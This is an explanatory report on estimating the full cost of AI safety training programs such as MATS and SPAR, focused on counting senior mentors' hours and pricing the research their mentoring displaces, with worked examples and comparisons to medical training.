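# How to price senior researchers' mentoring time in the cost of AI safety training

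## What training programs spend and what their budgets leave out

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or aims their developers never intended. Many people who want to do this work have little research experience, and a number of training programs have emerged since about 2021 to provide it. These programs pair each newcomer with an experienced researcher, the mentor, who directs the newcomer's research project for a few months. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, the organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026.

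Training programs know fairly well what they spend on newcomers, but the cost of mentors' time is harder to find in their budgets. A mentor usually draws a salary from a company, university or nonprofit, and the program may pay nothing for the time she spends mentoring. How much that time costs, if anything, depends on whose costs are counted.

### Two programs as they stand in 2026

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a full-time, in-person program. Its next cohort will work in Berkeley and London from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists the terms as 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, with a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS pays separately for travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners. It also advertises $24,000 per fellow for compute, the computing power used in experiments on AI models,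 and has announced a higher ceiling of $16,000 a month for technical projects. Stipend and compute can therefore come to $43,200 or more per fellow, before MATS pays for rent or staff. The staff include research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week and take over planning, progress checks and reporting that a mentor might otherwise do.

Most fellows then stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Each receives a stipend of $7,680 a month, or $46,080 to $92,160 in total, plus housing and compute. MATS said in January 2026 that about 75 percent of fellows continue, and estimated that the extension accounts for about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. A cost estimate that stops at week 12 therefore leaves out more than half of the fellows' time. It may leave out less than half of the mentors' time, because MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy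 by then.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by Kairos, is part-time and remote, and provides no housing. In the spring 2026 round, which lasted from February 16 to May 16, SPAR offered more than 130 projects and asked mentees to work 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors do much of the work. They propose the projects, decide what to ask applicants, and choose among them or turn them all down. SPAR estimates that each mentor then spends 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision. SPAR advertises the projects, handles the administration and requires regular written reports from mentees. The money it offers is for research expenses, such as compute and paid access to AI models, and each project can apply for up to $30,000.

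Most mentors in both programs have jobs elsewhere. MATS describes its mentors as academics, industry researchers and independent experts, and their profiles list employers such as the University of Oxford, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do) and Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. The employers of SPAR's spring 2026 mentors included Google DeepMind, the policy institute RAND, the British government's AI Security Institute and several universities. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest cohort, described in its *Summer 2026*. It connected some of those fellows with whole research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

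The two programs also share some mentors. Nina Panickssery, a 2023 MATS fellow who became a research scientist at Anthropic, has since mentored cohorts in both, according to MATS's alumni stories. Any hour she spends with a SPAR mentee is unavailable to MATS fellows. SPAR also accepts more junior mentors, from about the level of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so some of its mentoring hours may not come from senior researchers.

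### Whether the programs pay their mentors

SPAR has made the plainest statement on pay. In the mentor FAQ on its 2025 site, it wrote that neither mentors nor mentees received any funding from it, apart from compute for some projects, and it called itself a "volunteer research program" that year. Its page for spring 2026 mentors offers research expenses and does not mention pay, but mentors are probably still unpaid.

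It is unclear whether MATS pays its mentors. Its FAQ doesn't mention mentor pay, but the FAQ is written for applicants, who don't need to know what mentors earn, so the omission is weak evidence either way. An accurate estimate of the program's cost would require asking MATS directly.

Some programs do pay their mentors. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*, a job advertisement, offers $250 a session to people who guide a group of participants through a four-session project sprint. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, expects each session to take about five hours of work, so the rate is about $50 an hour. A mentor earns $1,000 per group for about 20 hours of work, and BlueDot records that as an expense. The payment may still be less than the hours are worth. If an experienced researcher's employer spends $150 on each hour of her work, she gives away about two-thirds of the value of her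 time when she mentors for $50 an hour.

### Why cash divided by placements is too low a price

The *cash cost* of a program is what it spends on stipends, staff, housing, offices, and compute. Dividing this by the number of people who end up working in AI safety gives the cash cost per researcher, which is not the full price of training one. MATS publishes one of the two figures needed for this calculation, reporting that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

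Some of those alumni would have entered the field without the program. A *counterfactual researcher* is someone who does AI safety research only because of the program, and the denominator should include only these people. Their number can be estimated without identifying them individually. 80,000 Hours notes that nearly 1,000 people whom BlueDot's courses reached now have full-time AI safety roles, and supposes that the courses made each of them around 10 percent more likely to join the field. That would credit BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 percent is a deliberately modest assumption that isn't based on measurement, and many of the roles are outside research, so the number of counterfactual researchers would be lower.

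The numerator is incomplete too, because cash spending leaves out the time of mentors whom somebody else pays. The *opportunity cost* of a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. A mentor's hour has an opportunity cost even when no money changes hands, because she could have spent it on her own research. From here on, a *mentor hour* means any hour that a senior researcher spends on a program, including selection, meetings, feedback and references. At MATS, for example, mentors review and rank applicants, often interview them, and later decide whether to endorse a fellow for the extension.

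MATS's published finances list gifts of cash and computing but no gifts of mentor time. The cash gifts for 2025 on its *Financial Transparency* page add up to about $20.9 million, though its spending that year may have been higher or lower. The page lists gifts of computing separately and gives a dollar value for most of them, including $100,000 for an award from Google in 2025 and $120,000 for access to OpenAI's products in 2026. MATS also advertises OpenAI researchers among the mentors for its winter cohort, but the page doesn't record any time they donate.

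Leaving mentors' time out of budgets affects how programs compare with one another, and it could even affect how they organise themselves. Suppose a program dismisses its research managers and asks the mentors to check on progress and chase the reports. Its cash cost falls, and if it places as many people as before, so does its cash cost per placement. A donor who goes by that ratio will think the program has become more efficient, when it has only moved the work from its own staff to people on someone else's payroll, who are quite possibly scarcer.

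80,000 Hours similarly leaves out mentors' time in a passing comparison of the nearly 100 careers with BlueDot's team of seven. It concludes that each staff member has probably contributed more than they would have in a role without such a multiplier. That may well be true, but BlueDot also engages mentors from outside the team, whose hours helped to produce those careers.

### One donated hour from four viewpoints

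Every cost estimate has a *viewpoint*, the party whose costs it counts. The four used here are the program, the funder, the mentor's employer and the whole field of AI safety. The cost of the same hour of mentoring depends on the viewpoint, and each figure can be correct.

In an example with invented figures, a nonprofit laboratory spends $150 on a researcher for every hour she works, counting salary, taxes and benefits. She spends one of those hours on a trainee's draft, and the training program pays her nothing for it.

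The program pays nothing for an hour of a senior researcher's mentoring. Its director can correctly leave that hour out of the budget, because a budget shows what the program must raise and spend.

The program's funder also pays nothing for the mentor's hour, unless it funds the mentor's employer too, which can happen because AI safety funders tend to have more than one grantee. If the same donor covers half of the laboratory's payroll, $75 of the hour's cost is the donor's money. Coefficient Giving contributes even more directly. It gave MATS about $15.5 million in 2025, and several of its own staff appear among MATS's mentors. When they mentor during working hours, Coefficient Giving pays for the program through both its grant and its own payroll, but MATS's accounts include only the grant.

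Her employer has paid $150 and lost an hour of her work. It may get something in return. SPAR tells prospective mentors that many past mentors have invited mentees back for further projects or hired them, and a laboratory that hires a trainee could reasonably book part of the hour as recruitment. If she had read the draft on a Sunday, her employer would have lost little or nothing, and she would have given up an hour of her own time.

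For the field as a whole, the relevant loss is *displaced research*, not the mentor's salary. Displaced research is the research she would have done in her mentoring hours, minus the research help the trainee gives back. That help can be large. SPAR recruits mentors by promising that they will expand their research output, and where the promise holds, the displaced research may be close to zero or negative.

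Adding the employer's $150 cost to the value of the research the field loses counts the same hour twice. Suppose an hour of the researcher's own work produces research worth $400 to the field, and the trainee's help in return for an hour of mentoring is worth $100.

| | She does research | She mentors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary cost to her employer | $150 | $150 | none |
| Her own research | $400 | $0 | $400 lost |
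| Research help from the trainee | $0 | $100 | $100 gained |

The employer pays the $150 in both cases, so mentoring does not cause that expense. Mentoring costs the field $300, the value of the research lost on net. Adding the salary to get $450 counts the same hour twice, once as salary and once as the research it would have produced. If the employer hires someone of equal ability to cover for her, it does spend another $150, but the $400 of research still gets done, so there is no loss of her research to add.

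Grants can also be counted twice. If a donor gives a program $1 million and the program spends it, an estimate for the whole field should include that $1 million only once.

### The basic formula

With a viewpoint fixed, the mentor's time can go into the sum alongside the cash:

**full cost per counterfactual researcher = (cash cost + mentor hours × hour price) ÷ counterfactual researchers**

If a program pays its mentors, that payment is already part of the cash cost, so the hourly price put on their time should cover only the value above it. For a BlueDot mentor whose time is valued at $150 an hour, that price is $100, because the $50 payment is already counted.

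The hour price can be set in two ways. The *salary price* is the mentor's full employment cost per hour, $150 in the example. The *research-value price* is what the displaced research was worth to the field, $300 in the example. Economists call the second kind a shadow price, a price for something that nobody sells on a market. An estimate should use only one of the two, for the reason shown in the table.

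A hypothetical program spends $1.5 million in cash and uses 2,000 mentor hours. Thirty of its trainees go on to do AI safety research, but half of them would have done so anyway, which leaves 15 counterfactual researchers. The program spends $50,000 in cash per placement and $100,000 per counterfactual researcher. Including mentor hours raises the cost per counterfactual researcher to $120,000 at the salary price or $140,000 at the research-value price. At this level of spending, uncertainty about how many trainees would have joined the field anyway affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the price of mentor time. The price of mentor time matters more when a program spends less cash. If this program spent only $150,000 and everything else stayed the same, each counterfactual researcher would cost $10,000 in cash alone, $30,000 with mentor hours at the salary price, or $50,000 with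 mentor hours at the research-value price.

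## Counting the mentor hours

The formula for full cost requires the number of mentor hours, which programs seldom publish. They usually publish the length of a weekly meeting, which leaves out the mentor's work before the first meeting, between meetings and after the last one. In the example at the end of this section, that work takes as much time as the meetings.

### What to log

The most reliable count would come from the mentors' calendars. A program can ask each mentor to log what she did, how long it took, and which trainees and other mentors took part. It then adds up all the mentors' hours and divides the total by the number of trainees it admitted.

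The log starts with the time mentors spend offering projects. SPAR mentors write a proposal for a project that mentees can finish in three months. MATS mentors describe their *stream*, the research agenda that fellows apply to join, along with the applicants they want and how often they will meet. Some also present projects in person. MATS's largest stream for summer 2026 opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects to the fellows. The time they spend pitching counts as mentor hours even if no fellow picks their project.

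Mentors also spend time selecting participants. For MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 429 people applied and 63 took part, about 15 percent, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. Most mentors set demanding questions or tasks, and someone had to read the answers. MATS bought an outside programming test to reduce this work, but it could afford tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to go through every application to decide who should take one. One mentor, who knew at least one applicant, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to avoid a conflict of interest, and complained that this took a lot of time without much benefit.

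Dividing each mentor's time only among her own trainees leaves out some of the hours spent on selection. In summer 2023, according to MATS, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the standard. Those hours still count toward the program's total, so they must be divided among the trainees other mentors admitted. MATS applicants may now also apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks where they advance, so several mentors may read the same person's answers.

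Selecting trainees can also teach them. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, and he has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. For the cohort that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem. He planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online phase and about 8 into the main program. People who leave after the online phase can still benefit from it. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers. An estimate can spread the hours he spent on the online phase across all 32 participants if it also divides by 32 to get the cost per trainee. If it counts only the final eight as trainees, it should assign all of those hours to them.

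During the program, the log should cover meetings, messages and reading. Several mentors in MATS's *Autumn 2026* commit to answering messages within a day, and one summer MATS mentor encourages daily updates. Mentors also comment on experiment plans and drafts, which can take an hour the trainee doesn't see. Sometimes other people do part of this work. In one autumn biosecurity stream, a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group gives feedback about once a week. Those hours should have their own line, because they are probably cheaper than the mentor's.

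The log should also include the hours mentors work after the main program ends, before any research help is subtracted. At MATS, mentors endorse fellows for the extension, which admits about 80 percent of applicants, and keep advising those who stay, though usually less often. Mentors also write references, or fill in the form that MATS sends to applicants' referees in place of a letter. At SPAR, many mentors and mentees keep working together after the official three months.

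Trainee surveys usually miss much of the time mentors spend. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 trainees how much time their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The answers would cover meetings and probably messages, but not project offers, selection, most private reading, endorsements or the extension.

### What programs, mentors and trainees report

That survey gives the best figures available, a median of 2.0 hours a week and a mean of 3.0. Most of the other figures are plans or general descriptions. The earliest is from MATS's *Summer 2022*, which gives a minimum of one hour a week with each trainee and says some mentors spend much more. A research manager in MATS's London office has since described 30 minutes a week as the default. Team Shard, a MATS stream that Alex Turner and Alex Cloud lead, advertises about 45 minutes with each trainee and contrasts this with streams where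 a remote mentor calls for half an hour.

The last column of the table converts each figure to mentor hours per trainee. For SPAR it assumes a mentor with four mentees.

| Program and period | Who reported it | Published figure | Mentor hours per trainee per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | Program staff | Mentors often have about 1–2 hours a week to talk with trainees | 1–2, if the figure is per trainee |
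| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Trainees | Median 2.0, mean 3.0 | 3.0 on average, if nobody shared a meeting |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | Program staff | 2–15 hours per mentor | 0.5–3.75 |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Program staff | 2–10 hours per mentor | 0.5–2.5 |
| Neel Nanda's stream, early 2026 | Mentor | 1.5 hours per pair, plus some messages | 0.75, plus messages |
| Team Shard, about 2025 | Mentors | About 45 minutes per trainee, plus a weekly team lunch | 0.75, plus a share of the lunch |
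| MATS, undated | Research manager | 30 minutes by default | 0.5 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Mentors | Mostly 30–60 minutes; 2–3 hours "not uncommon" in one stream | 0.5–1, sometimes up to 3 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Program staff | At least 1 hour, plus messages | 1 or more, if nobody shares a meeting |

The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does mathematical work on how neural networks behave, runs the stream with the longer meetings. Its trainees meet their mentor for at least an hour a week.

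The trainees' average of 3.0 hours is about three times what most mentors now plan to give. Mentors may have cut their hours since early 2024, perhaps because research managers took over some of the work. Or the hours may not have changed, because mentors tend to count only fixed meetings when they plan, while trainees also remember the extra call when an experiment broke and the long exchange of messages before a deadline. There is no good way to tell which explanation is right without logs from mentors. For a current cohort, 3.0 hours is better treated as a fairly high estimate than as the normal figure.

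### Why the same hour can appear as two

SPAR's range is easy to misuse because it covers the total hours a mentor spends on all her mentees each week. A mentor who spends eight hours on four mentees gives each of them two hours, so multiplying eight hours by the number of mentees would make her contribution four times too large.

Shared meetings cause a similar error when trainees report the hours. Nanda meets his trainees in pairs for 1.5 hours a week. If both trainees in a pair reported this accurately in a survey, a program that added up their answers would count three hours of his time instead of 1.5.

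Group meetings widen the gap between the hours trainees report and the hours a mentor spends. One MATS mentor from summer 2026 offers each trainee an hour alone each week and also holds a two-hour group meeting. With four trainees, the mentor spends six hours a week, or 1.5 per trainee, but each trainee would report three. The mentor says that outside collaborators may attend the group meeting. If he would have held it without the trainees, not all of those two hours are due to the program.

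Trainees' reports can undercount mentor hours when a project has co-mentors. In the Anthropic stream at MATS, each project has a primary mentor, and some co-mentors are just as involved. When two mentors meet one trainee for an hour, they spend two mentor hours, but the trainee may report only one.

Multiplying the mean hours per trainee by the number of trainees gives the total mentor hours, and using the median instead can give the wrong total. Suppose five trainees receive 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hours a week. The total is 15 hours, a mean of 3 each, but multiplying the median of 2 by five gives 10. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 63 trainees at the mean of 3.0 hours a week would have received 1,890 hours over the ten-week program. The median would give 1,260. The median is still useful to an applicant who wants to know what a typical trainee gets, though it may mislead even then. MATS found in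 summer 2023 that mentors fell into two clusters by the time they spent communicating with trainees, and a figure between the clusters describes few of them.

A mean from trainees' answers is worth checking against the mentors' own hours. Dividing 189 hours a week among the 23 mentors of that winter cohort gives about eight hours each, or one full working day, which is plausible for a mentor with two or three trainees. If the mentors remembered spending only four or five hours, the first explanation to check would be that several trainees had counted the same shared meetings.

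Interruptions are harder to count. One biosecurity mentor at MATS plans to meet a trainee for half an hour every Monday and Thursday. If the mentor needs 15 minutes to get back into other work after each meeting, the two meetings take an hour and a half, while a single one-hour meeting would take an hour and a quarter. Messages could add proportionally more time. Five three-minute replies would be logged as 15 minutes, but would take 90 if each one interrupted an experiment or a proof and required the same 15-minute recovery.

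The 15 minutes of recovery time is an assumption, and many messages probably require less. A trainee from early 2026 described mentors as mostly unavailable during the week, with patches of free time in which they answered questions. A mentor who replies between two meetings loses little time beyond the reply. Recovery time should therefore have its own line in the log and not be included in the mentor hours. The mentor spends it trying to get back to her research, so it should be counted with the displaced research.

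### A tally for one trainee

Taking the mean from the winter 2023–24 survey and the current length of the MATS program gives:

**3 hours × 12 weeks = 36 contact hours per trainee**

The survey covered a ten-week program, where the same rate would give 30 hours. The calculation assumes that mentors keep up this rate for two more weeks and, for now, that no trainees share meetings.

The rest of the tally needs more assumptions. Suppose a mentor receives 40 applications and admits four people, a 10% acceptance rate that is within the range MATS mentors reported for that winter. She spends half an hour on each application and an hour on each of eight interviews, or 28 hours in total. Selection therefore takes seven hours per trainee, because the time she spends on the 36 people she rejects also counts toward finding the four she admits.

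MATS says that 75 percent of fellows continue into the extension. The tally assumes that each of them stays for six months, or 26 weeks, and takes one hour of the mentor's time a week. That is 26 hours for each fellow who continues, or 19.5 hours averaged over all fellows in the main program.

| Activity | Assumption | Mentor hours per trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Project offer | 6 hours, divided among 4 trainees | 1.5 |
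| Selection | 28 hours, divided among 4 trainees | 7 |
| Meetings and messages | 3 hours a week for 12 weeks | 36 |
| Reading and preparation the trainee does not see | Half an hour a week for 12 weeks | 6 |
| Endorsement and references | 2 hours per trainee | 2 |
| Extension | 1 hour a week for 26 weeks, for 75 percent of trainees | 19.5 |
| **Total** | | **72** |

The total for each trainee is 72 hours, twice the contact time. For all four trainees it comes to 288 hours, a little more than seven 40-hour weeks of the mentor's year. Selection and the extension account for 26.5 of the 36 hours added per trainee, and a survey at the end of the main program would miss nearly all of those 26.5 hours.

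Of the assumptions tested one at a time, the length of the extension and the mentor's acceptance rate change the total most. The total rises to 91.5 hours if every trainee in the extension stays for 12 months, and falls to 52.5 if there is no extension. If the mentor accepts only 2.6 percent of her applicants, as the most selective MATS mentor did that winter, she must read about 154 applications to find four people. Selection then takes about 21 hours per trainee, which raises the total to about 86. Doubling the time for endorsements and references adds only two hours.

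The contact hours may be overstated. Twelve hours a week with four trainees is a lot for someone with another job. If she met them in pairs and both trainees in each pair reported the full meeting, the 36 contact hours become 18 and the total drops to 54.

Suppose the mentor in a stream with less contact spends 1.5 hours a week with each pair, as Nanda does, and half an hour a week on each trainee in the extension. Contact then takes nine hours per trainee over 12 weeks, and the extension adds an average of 9.75. With the other lines unchanged, the total is about 35 hours per trainee. Contact is only about a quarter of that, so pricing this stream by its weekly meetings would miss most of the mentor's time.

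A program that can't ask its mentors for a full log could start by asking how many trainees and mentors attend each meeting, how many applications each mentor reads, and how many hours a week the extension takes. In this example, the answers could change the total by more than all the remaining lines combined.

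## Estimating the research that mentoring displaces

The mentor in the last section's example spent 288 hours on four trainees. How much research the field lost depends on what she would have done with those hours and on what the trainees gave her in return.

The calculation is short:

**displaced research = hours × share taken from research − research help returned**

The *share taken from research* is the fraction of mentor hours that would otherwise have produced research. *Research help returned* is the trainees' useful work, measured as the hours the mentor would have needed to do it herself. Recovery time after interruptions comes entirely out of research, so all of it counts as a loss. The result is in hours of the mentor's own research, and a negative result means the field gained research.

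### What the hour would have gone to

One criterion MATS already uses to choose mentors is how a person would spend her time without the program's support. If she would have worked on her own research, the field loses an hour of that research for each hour she mentors.

If a mentor would otherwise have mentored in another program, the field loses no research. In winter 2023–24, Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers at the same time as MATS. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have spent the winter mentoring elsewhere, possibly in one of these programs. Moving an hour of mentoring from Astra to MATS still takes something from Astra's fellows, and some MATS trainees might have become researchers through Astra instead. One MATS trainee that winter named Astra as their likely alternative. The estimate should therefore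 count fewer counterfactual researchers for MATS and keep displaced research at zero.

Management is harder to classify because only some of it contributes to research. A mentor who gives up an hour of expense reports to see a trainee displaces no research. But helping her own staff with a failed experiment contributes to research, even if someone else runs the experiment, so if she skips that to see a trainee, the estimate should include the research displaced.

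When mentoring takes up a researcher's leisure time, the researcher loses something but the field loses very little. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described mentoring nine people at once in his evenings and spare time. He spent about two hours a week on each project, so his total hours depended on how many of the nine shared projects. Nine separate projects would take 18 hours a week, and five would take ten. Few people have 18 free hours a week alongside a full-time job. Nanda said he didn't know how much longer he would have the slack to take on MATS trainees.

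Many mentors probably draw on several of these at once. Physicians who teach students in Canadian community practices described the same mixture in interviews for *Rewards and recognition for Canadian distributed medical education preceptors*. Some worked longer days when they had a learner. Others saw patients more slowly or cut their clinical hours, and lost income.

### The average hour and the marginal hour

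The share of mentoring time that comes out of research probably rises as a mentor takes on more. A commenter on the forum thread *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work* writes that many people report being able to do only two to five hours of concentrated research or writing a day, and that they can do less demanding work as well. A moderate amount of mentoring might therefore fit around the research. The commenter is not a senior researcher and cites no measurements, but the argument explains why professors can teach without losing an hour of research for every hour of teaching.

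Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She can do 20 hours of concentrated research, has 14 hours of duties she can't drop, and spends the other six reading news, tidying her files and attending meetings she could skip. Mentoring takes up those six hours before it reduces her research time.

| Mentoring per week | Research lost per week | Average share taken from research | Share taken from the next hour |
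|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 0 hours | 0% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 4 hours | 40% | 100% |
| 14 hours | 8 hours | 57% | 100% |

At ten hours a week, the average hour of mentoring displaces 0.4 hours of research, but one more hour would displace a full hour. A funder deciding whether the program should exist needs the average, because closing it would free all ten hours. A director deciding whether to give this mentor another trainee needs the marginal figure, because the average would understate the research displaced by more than half.

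A half-hour call at ten in the morning can break up the best part of a research day, even when the mentor has free time in the afternoon. Mentoring hours also don't rise in proportion to the number of trainees. A mentor writes one project proposal however many people she admits, and a group meeting may last no longer with five people than with four. An additional trainee may therefore take fewer hours than the average trainee but displace more research per hour.

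When a program expands by recruiting new mentors, the average amount existing mentors give up may understate what the next recruit would give up. Researchers who give up little by mentoring, because they enjoy it or have time to spare, are likely to volunteer first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he finds supervising people fun, but that many researchers do it grudgingly.

### What MATS mentors said they gave up

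MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors how they would have spent the winter if they had not mentored. Of those who answered, 74 percent said mentoring took time from projects they were also pursuing outside MATS, and 26 percent said they would have spent some time on projects they had no time for during the program. MATS also asked how one more trainee would affect their work. Ninety-five percent said it would slow progress on their own projects, and 20 percent said it would take time from their other trainees.

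The 74 and 26 percent figures cover a mentor's whole commitment, so they relate to the average hour, while the 95 and 20 percent figures cover the next trainee and relate to the marginal hour. The 95 percent is higher than the 74 percent, as one would expect if mentors had used up most of their slack. This is only weak evidence, though, because the 95 percent covers progress on any of the mentor's own projects and the 74 percent covers only the projects they kept working on. Mentors who had shelved a project may account for much of the difference.

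The 26 percent may also have given up research, because a research project that a mentor has no time to start is displaced too. Together, the two answers suggest that most mentors, and possibly all of them, gave up some research.

Neither answer gives the share of mentoring hours used in the formula, because both percentages count mentors. If all mentors spent equal hours mentoring, and 74 percent of them would have spent half of those hours on research and the rest none, the share would be 37 percent. If the same 74 percent would have spent all of those hours on research, it would be 74 percent. MATS did not make this distinction when it defended its demanding admissions process, writing that 74 percent of mentors would have used their mentoring time for their own research, although the mentors had said only that there was a trade-off.

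The sample is also small, with only 23 mentors in the cohort. The 95 and 20 percent figures match 19 and 4 people out of 20, so one mentor changing their answer would move either figure by five points. The 74 percent figure matches 17 out of 23. If those 23 were a random sample of possible mentors, the true share could be anywhere from a little over half to nearly nine-tenths. All the answers also describe a hypothetical winter, and people may overestimate how much research they would have done in it.

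An estimate based only on this survey should use at least two values for the share. At 40 percent, the 288 hours in the example displace 115 hours of research, before subtracting any help the mentor gets in return. At 90 percent, they displace 259. A program could narrow the range by asking mentors directly about hours: "Of your last ten mentor hours, how many would have gone to research, to another program, to other work and to time off?" Asking the same about the *next* ten hours would give the marginal share. Both answers could be checked against the mentor's calendar from the months before the program.

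The 20 percent who would have taken time from other trainees need separate treatment, because those hours displace no research. The mentors would have spent them on the program anyway, but the other trainees may learn less. In the interviews described in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, team leads, founders and hiring managers raised a similar concern, that a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers. Adding a fifth trainee without adding mentor hours could still leave the program with fewer counterfactual researchers than its director expects.

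Mentors seem to have given up this time willingly. MATS was short of money that winter, and most mentors received fewer trainees than the maximum they had asked for. They may have expected the trainees' work to make up for the lost time. They may also have wanted to help newcomers, one of the benefits they mentioned most often, whether or not it helped their own research.

### What trainees give back

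Trainees can help their mentor's research in return by doing work the mentor wanted done. One winter mentor told MATS that a project to benchmark interpretability methods (methods for studying what happens inside AI models) was getting finished only because of the program. Another mentor credited an earlier cohort with a line of work on steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding to its internal activations. Turner lists research on steering vectors among Team Shard's results, along with a paper on removing unwanted knowledge from models. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, selected that paper as a spotlight in 2025.

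Nanda gives the most favourable account of how much time mentoring takes. He told The Inside View that "great research happens" with two hours a week from him per project, because the trainees do most of the work on their own. Over 12 weeks that comes to 24 hours in meetings. If he would have spent all 24 on his own research, the project makes up for them once it saves him 24 hours of work that he would otherwise have done or wanted done. A good paper could easily do that. But Nanda described himself as unusually extroverted, and a mentor who finds the meetings tiring may lose more than two hours a week.

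These accounts overrepresent success. Turner uses his page to recruit applicants, so he has little reason to describe projects that went nowhere. But in the winter survey, many fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this gap mainly to first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23 mentors and expected more progress than was possible in ten weeks. An estimate made before a program starts should therefore discount the benefit new mentors expect for their own research.

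The trainees' work also has to be work they would not have done anyway. When asked what they would most likely have done without MATS, 24 percent of the winter trainees chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent chose it with one. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.) If a trainee would have written half of a useful paper without the program, only the other half counts as a gain from the program.

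Counting papers is a poor way to estimate how much research a trainee's work gives back to the mentor. A paper with her name on it may concern a topic she thinks is minor, and a trainee may save her weeks of work without publishing anything. It is better to ask her how long she would have taken to produce the parts she can use, and how that work compares in value with the research she gave up. If she would have taken 40 hours, and thinks an hour of that work is worth half an hour of her own research, the trainee has made up for 20 hours of the research she gave up.

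It is easy to count recruits twice in this estimate. Vanessa Kosoy, a MATS mentor, said that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired for her agenda. By September 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought that seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. If those people entered AI safety research because of the program, they are already in the denominator as counterfactual researchers. Subtracting their later research from the mentor's displaced research would count their careers twice. But the time the mentor's team saved on its search for a new colleague can be subtracted.

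A trainee can also come back as a mentor. Alex Cloud joined Team Shard as a mentee in summer 2024 and became its co-mentor at the start of the next numbered MATS cohort. Alex Infanger, a later trainee, credits Cloud with teaching him to design and run experiments. Turner might otherwise have done that teaching. Cloud's hours still belong in the log, because he has a research job too. The saving is the research Turner would have given up in Cloud's place, minus the research Cloud gives up.

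Mentoring gives mentors practice in supervising. Mentors in the winter cohort estimated that it had improved their ability to mentor by 18 percent on average. One thought MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to supervise two or three interns the next summer instead of the one or two that would have felt manageable before. Nanda expected his practice with MATS trainees to help him lead others at Google DeepMind, and he later took over the interpretability team there. These gains are probably real, but they are hard to express in hours. A cautious estimate would count only the later savings in supervision time that a mentor can identify.

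### One net loss and one net gain

Suppose the mentor with 288 hours reports what she would have done with them:

| Alternative use | Hours | Research lost |
|---|---|---|
| Her own research | 180 | 180 |
| Mentoring in another program | 48 | 0 |
| Administrative work | 24 | 0 |
| Evenings and weekends | 36 | 0 |
| **Total** | **288** | **180** |

The share taken from research is 180 ÷ 288, or 62.5 percent. She also meets each of the four trainees once a week for 12 weeks and needs 15 minutes after each meeting to get back into her work. These 48 meetings add 12 hours of recovery time, bringing the loss to 192 hours.

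Two of the trainees produce something she can use. One runs a set of experiments that would have taken her 50 hours, and the other builds a dataset that would have taken her 22. The other two pursue ideas of their own that come to nothing. In total, the trainees return 72 hours:

**288 × 0.625 + 12 − 72 = 120 hours of displaced research**

The net loss is 30 hours per trainee, or three full working weeks in total for the mentor. She would break even if the trainees returned 192 hours of useful work instead of 72, or if they still returned 72 but only about 21 percent of her mentor hours came out of research.

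A mentor in the lower-contact stream from the last section spends about 140 hours on her four trainees. She does most of her mentoring in the evening, so only 30 percent of those hours, or 42, displace research. She has finished her own work by then, so there is no recovery time to add. One pair of trainees completes a study that she had wanted to do but never found time for, and that would have taken her 120 hours. She values an hour of that study at two-thirds of an hour of her main research, so it returns the equivalent of 80 hours. Without the program, the trainees would have worked at ordinary software companies, so the field would have had none of this help.

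**140 × 0.30 − 80 = −38 hours of displaced research**

The field gains the equivalent of 38 hours of her research, plus whatever the trainees go on to do. This gain depends heavily on the one study. If it fails and the other pair also produces nothing, the field loses 42 hours. Over many cohorts, her mentoring would produce a net gain on average only if such a study succeeded a little more than half the time.

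### Measured evidence from hospitals and a software firm

Some other fields measure output closely enough to show how it changes when experts train people. *Impact of Medical Trainees on Efficiency and Productivity in the Emergency Department* (Valentine, Poulson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 American studies that compared emergency care with and without trainees. Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, increased the amount of work the supervising physician completed, while medical students made no measurable difference.

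One of the studies compared 1,935 shifts with residents and 2,199 without a learner. With residents, physicians saw 0.12 more patients an hour, or about one more in eight hours. Another found a larger gain of 0.4 patients an hour. On the 514 shifts with students, physicians saw as many patients an hour as on shifts without a learner. Valentine and colleagues put the additional revenue from residents at $26.30 an hour. Patients usually waited longer when a trainee was involved, with a median increase of 26 minutes across the measurements for residents. Physicians can see more patients an hour even when each patient waits longer if the resident and the physician work on different patients at the same time.

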